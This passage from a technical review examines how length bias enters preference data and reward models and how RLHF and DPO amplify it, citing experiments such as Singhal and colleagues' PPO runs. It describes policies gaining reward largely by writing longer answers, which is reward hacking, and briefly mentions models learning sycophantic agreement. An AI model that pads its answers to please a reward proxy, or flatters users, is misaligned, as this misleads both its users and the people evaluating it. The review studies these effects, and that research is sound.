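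When a judge sees every pair in both orders, averaging its verdicts by position without tracking which answer was longer cancels out any preference for length. *Judging the Judges* avoids this by matching each verdict to the longer answer. Norman and colleagues limit their conclusion to a single set of judging instructions. The newest judges show a correlation near zero, but they were not tested on the padded pairs, whose five judges all date from 2025 or earlier.

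Length may matter most when two answers are about equally good. In *AudioJudge* (2025), models judged pairs of spoken answers that human raters had called ties. When one transcript was at least five tokens longer than the other, every model tested tended to prefer the longer answer. Ties made up only about 20% of the data, and the bias barely affected the ranking of the systems being evaluated. The bias could matter more in a preference dataset, where every pair needs a chosen and a rejected response, so length may decide which of two equally good answers is chosen.

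A length-biased judge doesn't always produce a dataset with a large length gap. GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback, yet in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the length differences in its preference pairs were almost balanced. One possible reason is that GPT-4 scored each answer on four separate criteria instead of choosing an overall winner. But *Olmo 3* reports that a newer GPT judge, used in a similar way, favoured longer answers.

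### The models that write the answers

A length gap can also arise without a judge. Geng and colleagues' delta-learning heuristic labels a larger model's answer as chosen and a smaller model's as rejected. It is based on the hypothesis that a policy can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, even if the model that wrote the better one is no stronger than the policy.

If the larger model's answer is always labeled as chosen, the average length gap between chosen and rejected responses equals the difference between the two models' average lengths, whether or not the extra text is useful. *Olmo 3* reports that larger models tend to write longer answers, so this rule tends to make chosen responses longer.

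This tendency doesn't hold in every model family. In their audit, Curci and colleagues found an exception in the OLMo 2 pairs. A developer can estimate the length gap by generating only a few hundred answers with each model, but can't infer it from model size alone.

Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce the length gap. Curci and colleagues prove that if one model shows a habit more often than the other, the habit predicts the label equally well in a dataset of any size. Drawing on many models weakens the pattern, because a model that writes long answers will supply the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected one in others. But if stronger models generally write longer answers, a developer who ranks a pool of models by strength will still get a length gap.

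Formatting, like length, can reveal which model wrote an answer. Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected answers to school mathematics problems, using only formatting such as bold text and hash marks. They tried it on two pairs of models, one of them an OLMo 2 pair with almost no length gap. Given a random chosen answer and a random rejected one, the classifier would rank them correctly 83% of the time for one pair and essentially always for the other.

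The evidence that such habits affect the trained model is indirect. During DPO training, policies learned to give the chosen response the higher implicit reward more reliably when the data came from a single pair of models than when it consisted of judge-labelled answers from many models. The difference in accuracy was about 27%. But the single-pair data produced worse benchmark results. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gained 4.8 points on average from the judge-labelled data and lost 0.1 points on average across the single-pair datasets. Curci and colleagues conclude that the policies trained on single-pair data were learning to recognise the two models' habits instead of better answers.

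To test this, they built pairs from nine models, again without a judge, because they considered it impractical to remove individual habits from such a varied dataset. Average results improved for three of the four policies they trained but stayed well below those from the judge-labelled data. Length probably wasn't the main cause of the poor results, because the training loss divided each implicit reward by the answer's length, and the OLMo 2 pairs also did badly.

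Research on sycophancy also suggests that preference pairs can teach more than their subject matter. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that models can learn a habit of agreeing with users from pairs unrelated to agreement. In some of its experiments, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones.

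### Picking the best and the worst

Pairing the best-scoring of several answers with the worst widens the length gap if scores rise even weakly with length. For answers to a single prompt, the expected length delta is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \rho\, s\, d_n$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between score and length, $s$ is the standard deviation of the lengths, and $d_n$ is the expected distance between the highest and lowest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The formula is exact if scores and lengths are jointly normal, and otherwise a rough guide. With a modest correlation of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 100 tokens, it gives:

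| Answers per prompt | $d_n$ | Expected length delta, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 34 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 62 |
| 16 | 3.53 | 106 |

The scorer is equally biased in all three rows. The gap triples because the best and worst of 16 answers are further apart in score, and therefore in length, than two random answers. With four answers, drawing the rejected response at random from the three that weren't chosen would reduce the expected gap from 62 tokens to 41. Longer answers to a prompt may also score higher because they tend to be more complete, and picking the extremes widens the gap in that case too.

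The length of the chosen answer depends on the scorer as well as the number of answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares the lengths of the answers that different reward models select from many samples. ODIN, an earlier reward model designed to reduce length bias, mostly shifted selection towards medium-length answers and did little to increase the share of short ones.

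Developers can introduce the same bias after labelling, when they keep only part of a dataset. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) describes a method that uses reward models to choose which pairs to keep, and warns that any length bias in these models would carry over into the selection. To prevent this, the method balances lengths in the reward models' training data and adds a length penalty to their loss.

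The same concern applies to selecting pairs by DPO's implicit reward, which is a sum over tokens. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* tests dividing this sum by length and finds that selection works better without the division. Keeping the longest 10% of pairs also beat random selection, but did clearly worse than the full method. Long pairs may therefore be more useful for training on average, even if selecting them makes the dataset less typical.

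### Models that label their own answers

A model trained with DPO can score new answers with its own implicit reward, so developers can use it to label data for another round of training. Chen and colleagues tested this on two models already trained on UltraFeedback. For each prompt, the current model wrote 16 answers. The one with the highest implicit reward became the chosen response, and the one with the lowest became the rejected response. They then trained the model on these pairs and repeated the process.

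In the first round, the chosen responses averaged 1,031 characters (roughly 260 tokens) longer than the rejected ones. The pairs in UltraFeedback, the original training data, had been almost balanced in length. The gap grew because, as described earlier in this section, the score rises with length and each pair consists of the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 answers.

Chen and colleagues argue that the gap reinforces itself over several rounds. Training on the new pairs makes the model write more long answers, and those that score well become chosen responses in the next round. The 1,031-character gap comes from the first round only, so it doesn't measure later growth.

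To break the cycle, Chen and colleagues subtracted a penalty for length before choosing the best and worst answers:

$$r_{\text{LR}}(x,y) = \beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] - \alpha\,|y|$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of characters in the answer, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. They tried different values of $\alpha$, rebuilt the pairs each time, and kept the value that brought the mean length delta closest to zero. This needed no extra training, because only the labels changed. With $\alpha = 0.023$, an answer lost 23 points of reward for every 1,000 characters, and the mean delta fell from 1,031 characters to −21.

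They then trained the smaller of the two models, Zephyr 7B, on pairs made with no penalty, with the chosen penalty, and with twice that penalty. GPT-4 Turbo compared the resulting models' answers with its own on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions. The length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. These results come from training on the self-labelled pairs alone:

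| Length penalty $\alpha$ | Average answer, characters | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,570 | 15.4% | 13.3% |
| 0.023 | 2,109 | 19.3% | 18.9% |
| 0.046 | 876 | 9.1% | 14.4% |

The chosen penalty made answers 18% shorter and improved both win rates. Doubling it cut answers to about a third of their unpenalised length and lowered both win rates, so the stronger penalty did more than remove padding, at least in GPT-4 Turbo's judgement. The best results came with labels that favoured neither long nor short answers on average, but Chen and colleagues tried only three penalties in this comparison, so an untested value in the range could work better.

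The labels also reflected more than a preference for length. On 500 pairs of the model's own answers, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o's choice 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same UltraFeedback data.

### Judgements and artefacts

When a person or an LLM judge prefers the longer answer, the label reflects a judgement of the text. That judgement may be sound, if the answer is more complete, or mistaken, if the judge took filler for care. The delta-learning heuristic labels the larger model's answer as chosen without judging the text, so any length gap it produces comes from the choice of models, even if the larger model usually writes the better answer.

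Picking the best and worst answers exaggerates any existing relationship between score and length, so the resulting length gap comes partly from the judgements and partly from the selection. Self-labelling also starts from earlier judgements, but the labels Chen and colleagues' model had learned from were nearly balanced in length, so their gap of 1,031 characters came mostly from the procedure.

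A developer can reduce the artefacts without overruling any annotator, by using different models, pairing less extreme answers or penalising length in the labelling score. A length gap that comes from annotators' preferences is harder to correct, because some of the longer answers may have been better.

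## How does a length gap enter the training signal?

A length gap affects training the same way whether it comes from sound judgement, annotator bias or how developers built the pairs. The gap can reach the policy through a reward model or directly through the DPO loss.

### Length as an omitted variable

Suppose a reward model scores an answer by its quality plus a fixed amount $b$ for every token:

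$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + b\,|y|$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of the recorded label is then

$$p(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(q(x,y_c) - q(x,y_r) + b\Delta\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is the length delta. Fitting the model means finding the $q$ and $b$ that make the labels most probable.

Take an extreme case in which the model can count tokens but can't tell good answers from bad ones, so the quality terms cancel. Every pair differs by 100 tokens, and the longer answer wins 60% of the time. If $c = 100b$ is the longer answer's advantage in reward, the average penalty is

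$$-0.6 \log \sigma(c) - 0.4 \log\big(1 - \sigma(c)\big)$$

This is smallest when $\sigma(c) = 0.6$, so $c = \ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ and $b$ is about 0.004 per token. The penalty falls only from 0.693 to 0.673, but any improvement is enough to make $b$ positive.

A positive $b$ doesn't prove that the annotators preferred longer answers. Suppose each pair has one correct and one incorrect answer, and the correct one is longer in two thirds of pairs. The annotators ignore length and pick the correct answer 80% of the time. The longer answer still wins 60% of the time, because $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.2 = 0.6$.

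The weight that a reward model puts on length now depends on how well it can identify the correct answer. The table gives the fitted weights, in log-odds, if the model's mistakes are unrelated to length:

| How often the model identifies the correct answer | Weight on seeming correct | Weight on being longer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 0.20 |
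| 100% | 1.39 | 0 |

The length weight picks up the effect of the part of correctness that the model can't measure. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Even a model that identifies the correct answer 90% of the time puts about half as much weight on length as a model that is guessing.

*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) uses a causal diagram to describe the same problem, with length as a confounder, though it assumes the link between length and the features people care about. The training record that Singhal and colleagues examined fits the idea that length is easier to learn than quality. When their reward models were confidently wrong, they had nearly always scored the longer answer higher.

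The weight on length can also carry over to prompts that need only a short answer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) warns that if many preferred answers are highly detailed, a Bradley–Terry reward model may reward detail on every prompt. Training on preference pairs from essay prompts could then raise the score of a padded answer about how to boil water.

The usual remedy is to measure the omitted variable and add it to the model. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) does this for Compar:IA, a French arena where people vote on pairs of answers, by adding differences in presentation to a Bradley–Terry model of which language model wins. This works because presentation is easy to measure. For a reward model, length is easy to count, but the omitted variable is quality, which the reward model is supposed to estimate.

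Even with better estimates of quality, labels can't distinguish a feature that deserves reward from one that every annotator overvalues by the same amount, as Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove in *BA-DPO*. For example, adding 0.41 to the reward of every long answer and subtracting 0.41 from every annotator's bias towards long answers leaves the probability of every label unchanged. The labels can show that one annotator favours length more than another, but not how much they should all favour it.

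Collecting more labels may not remove a bias toward longer answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that independent errors shrink when developers combine many judgements, but a systematic shift can persist and enter the reward model. The paper doesn't measure the size of this effect in real systems.

### Why optimisation amplifies a small preference

With the length term included, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective is, up to normalisation,

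$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{q(x,y)/\beta}\; e^{b|y|/\beta}$$

If two equally good answers differ by 100 tokens and the longer one's reward is 0.41 higher, the longer one should win 60% of comparisons. With $\beta = 0.1$, that reward difference also multiplies the policy's odds of writing the longer answer over the shorter one by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. If the reference model wrote the two equally often, the new policy writes the longer one 98% of the time.

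Bradley–Terry rewards describe how often an answer wins, but the objective treats them as a quantity to maximise, and dividing by a small $\beta$ lets modest reward differences decide which answers the model favours. Ferrara and colleagues derive the same factor, $e^{c/\beta}$, for any feature with an extra reward of $c$. They also tested this amplification by adding signatures to UltraFeedback answers and simulating annotators who favoured certain groups of names. The preference was about 1.0 in log-odds, enough for a favoured name to win 73% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers. DPO raised the share of favoured names from about half to between 96% and 99%.

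A signature can only be present or absent, but an answer can keep growing. Suppose the reference model's answers to a prompt have normally distributed lengths with a standard deviation of $s$ tokens. Raising the mean length by $m$ tokens earns $bm$ in reward and costs $\beta m^2/(2s^2)$ in KL penalty. Each additional token earns the same reward but costs more than the last, and the two balance at

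$$m = \frac{b\,s^2}{\beta}$$

With $b = 0.004$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $s = 50$, the mean rises by 100 tokens, and doubling $s$ to 100 makes it rise by 400. Halving $\beta$ doubles the increase. Park and colleagues saw an effect in the same direction when they trained DPO models with three values of $\beta$, as smaller values produced longer answers.

The role of $s$ is a special case of a result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which expresses the change in a behaviour as a covariance under the model before optimisation. Applied to length, it gives

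$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[|y|\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[|y|\big] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(|y|,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

Training makes answers longer if the reference model's longer answers tend to have larger values of $e^{r/\beta}$. If the reference model always wrote the same number of tokens for a prompt, the length would not change, however much the reward favoured longer answers. The exponential also gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring answers, so a reward model that is neutral about length on average can still lengthen answers if the few that score highest are long.

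The preference dataset doesn't appear in this formula, so a length gap in the pairs matters only if the reward fitted to them is also higher for longer answers from the reference model. Those answers can differ a lot from the ones in the dataset.

### Ending an answer

A language model ends an answer by choosing a special end-of-answer token. At every step this token competes with all the possible next words. If $h_t$ is the probability of ending at step $t$, given that the answer has lasted that long, the probability of a length of $n$ tokens is

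$$P(|y| = n) = h_n \prod_{t=1}^{n-1} (1 - h_t)$$

To write longer answers, a policy has to lower its stopping probability $h_t$ at some of the steps where it would otherwise have stopped. A tiny reduction can be enough. Lowering a constant $h_t$ from 0.5% to 0.33% raises the average answer length from 200 tokens to 300, and the policy's relative preferences among words can stay the same.

The KL penalty hardly discourages longer responses. The change from 200 to 300 tokens has a divergence of about 0.095, which lowers the reward by 0.0095 at $\beta = 0.1$. At $b = 0.004$, the extra 100 tokens raise it by 0.4.

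In this simple model, the penalty may never stop the growth in length. Each added token makes a length 0.5% less probable under the reference model, but the reward multiplies its weight by $e^{b/\beta} = 1.04$. The weights then grow without limit, and no best policy exists. Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, observes that DPO's derivation overlooks this possibility, since the normalising factor $Z(x)$ may not exist unless lengths are bounded or the reward falls with length.

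A much weaker preference does have a finite solution. With $b = 0.0002$, the longer of two equally good answers that differ by 100 tokens wins only 50.5% of the time, but the best policy's answers still average 332 tokens instead of 200.

Real models usually stop when an answer is complete rather than at a constant rate, so their lengths vary less than in this example, and developers also cap them. A real reward may also level off or fall as answers become very long. The linear term is an assumption. Malladi instead assumes that a judge model's reward is length times a reward per token, so extra length helps an answer if its reward per token is positive and hurts it if negative.

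Training on preference pairs directly changes the probability of the end-of-answer token. Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 200. DPO lowers the probability of ending where the rejected response ended and raises it where the chosen one ended. It also raises the probability of every other token in the chosen response, which slightly lowers the probability of ending at each of those steps.

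The two responses in a preference pair contain different text, so the policy learns a general habit of writing longer answers only if it can represent how long its answer is so far. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) found that neural networks trained to predict the end token tracked length in their internal states, while otherwise identical networks not trained to predict it did not. Those experiments predate today's language models.

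In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of the end token before and after DPO. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 912 pairs of very short replies for therapy conversations with autistic children. At the point where a reference reply ended, the DPO model was substantially less likely to stop than the supervised model it started from. The average reply grew from 9.5 to 17.8 tokens, and repeated four-token sequences became about four times as common.

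Chosen replies in this dataset averaged 16.3 characters and rejected ones 12.8, so a length gap may have contributed. But Lai and colleagues also found that DPO shifted the probabilities of tokens the two replies shared, which suggests a broader loss of precision. The dataset is small and specialised, and the measurements don't prove that the weaker end token caused the longer replies.

Changing only the end token's probability would be a better test of cause. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) proposes gradually lowering it in image-captioning models, on the hypothesis that this is enough to produce longer text. The paper treats what the model would do in response as an open empirical question. The same question applies to preference training, where a model that has become less likely to stop could add useful detail or padding.

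### DPO's sum over tokens

In DPO, the implicit reward is a sum with one term per token:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at step $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. Suppose the policy gives every token a probability about 1% higher than the reference model does, so the log-ratio at each token is about 0.01. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer of 300 tokens has a reward of 0.3 and an answer of 200 tokens has a reward of 0.2, a difference of 0.1. If the longer answer has 1,200 tokens instead, the difference is 1.0. The rewards differ only because the longer answer's sum has more terms.

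Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that DPO is sensitive to length even without biased labels, because it calculates a response's reward by summing over its tokens. They say this sum overestimates the chosen response's reward when that response is the longer of the two, so the pair contributes more to training, and underestimates it when the response is shorter, so the pair contributes less. DPO would then learn from long, plausible answers and neglect short, sound ones. Lu and colleagues consider the problem specific to DPO, because an ordinary reward model outputs a single number for the whole response.

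Their own formula for the gradient doesn't fully support this account. If $u$ is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, the gradient for one pair is

$$-\beta\, \sigma(-u) \left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y_c|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{c,t} \mid x, y_{c,<t}) - \sum_{t=1}^{|y_r|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{r,t} \mid x, y_{r,<t})\right]$$

The factor $\sigma(-u)$ falls as $u$ rises. It is 0.48 for the pair with a difference of 0.1 and 0.27 for the pair with a difference of 1.0. If the 200-token answer is chosen and the 1,200-token answer rejected, $u$ is −1.0 and the factor is 0.73. An inflated reward therefore reduces a pair's weight, and pairs with a short chosen response get more weight.

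The sums in the brackets can still favour long responses. Each token contributes one term, so a chosen response of 1,200 tokens contributes six times as many terms as one of 200. This could outweigh the smaller factor, but the update isn't necessarily six times as large, because the gradients of different tokens can partly cancel. A larger update also doesn't necessarily make answers longer, since most of its terms concern word choice.

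The numerical example also assumes that the policy has made every token more probable. If each logarithm were −0.01, the 1,200-token answer's reward would be 1.0 lower than the shorter answer's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) claims that the unnormalised sum penalises verbosity, because longer sequences have lower log-probabilities. This reasoning leaves out the reference model, whose log-probabilities fall with length in the same way.

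Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, base their argument on the probability of the whole answer. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the two responses and find that

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}$$

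Long answers have extremely low probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a 300-token answer is less probable than a 200-token one by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. If the longer answer is the chosen response, the DPO loss is about $10^{30}$ times as sensitive to its probability as to the rejected response's probability. Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO disproportionately favours long chosen responses.

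The formula is correct, but training adjusts the model's weights, not the probabilities themselves. The chain rule adds a factor that cancels the huge ratio:

$$\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

When an answer is very improbable, the derivative of the loss with respect to its probability is large, but the derivative of that probability with respect to the weights is small. Multiplying the two gives the same gradient as Lu and colleagues', in which length matters only through the number of terms and the reward difference $u$.

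Liu and colleagues also suggest that raising the probability of a long chosen response makes answers longer, while lowering the probability of a rejected response may not affect length. If so, DPO would lengthen answers even with balanced data, but this is a conjecture. When DPO makes a word in a rejected response less probable, the freed probability can go to other words or to the end-of-answer token, and the loss formula doesn't determine how that change generalises to new answers.

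### Biased data or a biased loss?

At the start of DPO training, $u$ is zero and every pair has the same weight. If chosen and rejected responses have the same distribution of lengths, then at each position equally many of each continue and equally many stop. A policy whose predictions depended only on position would therefore receive no net push towards longer or shorter answers. The sum over tokens can amplify an existing length gap, but it doesn't create one in this first step.

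Later in training, the weights of the pairs diverge and the balance may break down. The two explanations then make different predictions:

| Training pairs | If only the labels favour length | If the loss favours length too |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen responses longer | Longer answers | Longer answers, perhaps by more |
| Lengths balanced | No systematic change from length | Longer answers |
| Chosen responses shorter | Shorter answers | Less shortening, or even longer answers |

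Ordinary preference datasets can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict longer answers when chosen responses are longer. Lu and colleagues made a more informative comparison by training on two subsets of UltraFeedback, one in which every chosen response was shorter than the rejected one and one in which every chosen response was longer. Even if chosen and rejected responses have the same average length across a dataset, the labels can still affect length, because opposite gaps on different kinds of prompts can cancel out.

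Another possible test is to compare length with another favoured feature. In the human-labelled dataset MultiPref, Ferrara and colleagues found that annotators favoured answers with at least 1.5 times as many words as their partner by 0.99 in log-odds, and answers with Markdown formatting by 0.98. DPO lengthened a 0.5-billion-parameter model's answers by 96 tokens, from an average of 289. The share with Markdown rose only from 58.3% to 61.8%, which is within the uncertainty from repeating the training.

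DPO may have barely changed the formatting rate for reasons other than treating length specially. Longer answers probably contain Markdown more often, so length may account for part of Markdown's apparent advantage in the labels. The researchers also adjusted the formatting rate for answer length, which removes any increase that comes from writing more. And if a model nearly always uses Markdown for some prompts and nearly never for others, the covariance formula allows little change in the rate. DPO did learn some preference for formatting, since its implicit reward predicted labels better on pairs that differed in formatting.

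The same experiments included SamPO, Lu and colleagues' version of DPO, which compares equal numbers of tokens from both responses. If the unequal sums were the main cause of the longer answers, SamPO should have shortened them. With the smaller model, however, SamPO's answers averaged 421 tokens and DPO's averaged 385. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the two methods produced answers of about the same length. Lu and colleagues report that SamPO reduced verbosity in their own tests, so the effect of removing the unequal sums seems to depend on the data or the training setup.

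Park and colleagues found that DPO's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the training datasets, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on answers written by the DPO-trained policy. They concluded that DPO exploits length outside its training distribution, much as a policy exploits a separate reward model.

Some of that correlation follows from the definition of the implicit reward. When the policy writes an answer, the expected value of each token's log-ratio is

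$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right] = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) \ge 0$$

When the policy generates an answer, each token adds a non-negative amount to the implicit reward on average, so longer answers tend to accumulate more reward whatever the policy has learned. When the reference model generates the answer, the expected log-ratio is zero or negative, so longer answers tend to accumulate less. A correlation between length and implicit reward on the policy's own answers is therefore weak evidence that a preference for length made them long.

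This effect can't influence standard DPO training, because the loss never uses the policy's own answers. It can matter when a model labels its own answers, and may partly explain the large length gap in Chen and colleagues' self-labelled pairs.

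## Do reward models use length as a stand-in for quality?

A reward model that can't measure quality well is likely to rely on length instead if the two are correlated in its training pairs. Singhal and colleagues tested this in 2023 on the three datasets they had audited, WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. They trained a separate reward model on each dataset, then used PPO to train a policy against it. Their main experiments all used 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama. Reward models have changed considerably since then, and experiments from 2026 show more mixed results.

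### Correlation between reward and length

The table gives the average correlation Singhal and colleagues found between length and reward for answers to the same prompt, with two accuracies for comparison.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label agrees with "pick the longer answer" | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Label agrees with the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
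| Longer answer gets the higher reward (estimate) | 76% | 69% | 73% |

The last row puts the correlations on the same scale as the accuracies. If lengths and rewards are jointly normal, the longer of two answers gets the higher reward with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. On WebGPT, the reward model would score the longer answer higher about 76% of the time, although annotators preferred it only 56% of the time. The difference is smaller on Stack and RLCD, but in the same direction. This is a rough comparison. The reward models scored freshly sampled answers, not the ones in the dataset, and mistakes in the labels pull the first row towards 50%.

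A high correlation doesn't prove that a reward model uses length. If longer answers to a question are more complete, a reward model that measured completeness perfectly and ignored length would produce the same correlation. This explanation is weakest for WebGPT, whose reward model agreed with the labels only about six points more often than the length rule did, so it had learned little about whatever else the annotators cared about.

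Reward models don't have to favour length. Singhal and colleagues trained another one on Anthropic's harmlessness labels, and its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. PPO with this reward model didn't lengthen answers. Refusals are usually short and often harmless, so the direction of the correlation seems to depend on which quality is being labelled.

### How much of the reward gain comes with length?

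PPO raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues capped answers at about 256 tokens, so nearly every Stack answer must have reached the cap. Without the cap, the increase on Stack would probably have been larger.

Rewards rose as well. To find out how much of the rise came with the extra length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket, they subtracted the starting model's average reward from the PPO model's. They then averaged these differences, weighting each bucket by the number of answers in it:

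$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{PPO}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{start}}\right)$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers from both models combined in bucket $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and $\bar r_b$ is an average reward within the bucket. NRG stands for non-length reward gain.

Suppose answers fall into two buckets, short and long, and a model writes 100 answers before PPO and 100 after. Before PPO, it writes 80 short answers with an average reward of 1.0 and 20 long ones with an average of 2.0, so its overall average is 1.2. After PPO, it writes 20 short answers averaging 1.1 and 80 long ones averaging 2.1, so its overall average is 1.9. The total gain is 0.7, but the gain within each bucket, which is the non-length reward gain, is only 0.1, or 14% of the total. The other 86% comes from writing long answers more often.

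| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Non-length share with a stronger KL penalty | 15% | 57% | 19% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the policy's reward gain came from writing longer answers. Length seems to account for much less of the gain on Stack, but Singhal and colleagues note that answers there were already close to the length limit before PPO, which left little room to gain reward through length.

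The 2% figure for WebGPT is unreliable because the calculation requires buckets with answers from both models, and PPO had lengthened the answers so much that there were few of these. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with three times the KL penalty, which kept the average WebGPT answer to 120 tokens. The non-length share rose to 15%, which is still small but probably the more reliable estimate.

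Bucketing by length also mixes answers to different prompts. The starting model may write 200 tokens only when a question needs them, while the PPO model writes 200 tokens for simple questions too. The difference between their rewards in the same bucket then partly reflects the different questions, which could make the non-length gain look larger or smaller than it is.

Even a perfect version of this test would count the reward for useful additions as a gain from length. One WebGPT question is which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. The starting model answered "paper cups and plastic cups". After PPO, the model correctly picked iron nails and aluminium nails, then added about 150 words, much of it on why a magnet wouldn't help with the other three mixtures. The extra words moved the answer to a higher length bucket, so any reward for the correction would also count as a gain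 from length. Bucketing can show that a policy gained little reward at a given length, but not that the added text was padding.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what an answer says:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $L$ is a target length, which they set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward rises with length to a maximum of 1 at $L$ tokens, then falls. An answer 50% shorter or longer than the target has a reward of 0.5.

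They compared the trained models with the starting model on 500 prompts per dataset. The judges were AlpacaFarm's 12 simulated annotators, which use OpenAI models to imitate human choices. The table gives win rates against the starting model, with average token counts in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
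| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| No training, longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A formula that uses only token count did about as well as reward models fitted to tens of thousands of preferences. The first two rows differ by at most 2 points. With 500 prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the experiment doesn't show which method is better.

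The simulated judges may have liked longer answers, which could explain the results on Stack, where all four methods produced answers of about 250 tokens and won 57% to 59% of the time, even without training. It doesn't explain the results on WebGPT or RLCD. On those datasets, picking the longest of eight answers produced longer text than training on the length-only reward did, but won only about half the comparisons.

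Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty made the difference. Repetitive filler is improbable under the starting model, so a policy that reaches its target length with filler incurs a larger penalty than one that adds description. Without the KL penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD were longer and won less often, which fits this explanation. But the experiment doesn't measure what the added text contained, so this remains a hypothesis.

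This result could mean that the reward models contributed nothing useful beyond length, or that they contributed something the simulated judges couldn't detect. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may themselves favour length, and they had no human ratings of these answers to check against.

The models were also small, and the researchers trained them with LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Larger reward models might depend less on length because they are better at recognising quality. When Singhal and colleagues tried models with 13 billion parameters, accuracy improved only slightly.

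### How the preference for length develops in training

To find the source of the correlation, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five epochs, or passes through the data. After each epoch from the second on, they subtracted the rejected response's reward from the chosen response's reward for every training pair. They call a pair's average difference across these epochs the model's confidence on that pair. A large positive value means the model ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, and a large negative value means it ranks the pair incorrectly by a wide margin.

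The models' confidence on most pairs stayed near zero throughout training, so they had learned little from those pairs. Singhal and colleagues then grouped the pairs by confidence and measured how often the chosen answer was the longer one in each group. This share rose almost in proportion to confidence, from nearly none where the model was confidently wrong to nearly all where it was confidently right. The pattern was clearest for WebGPT, which also had the smallest non-length reward gain.

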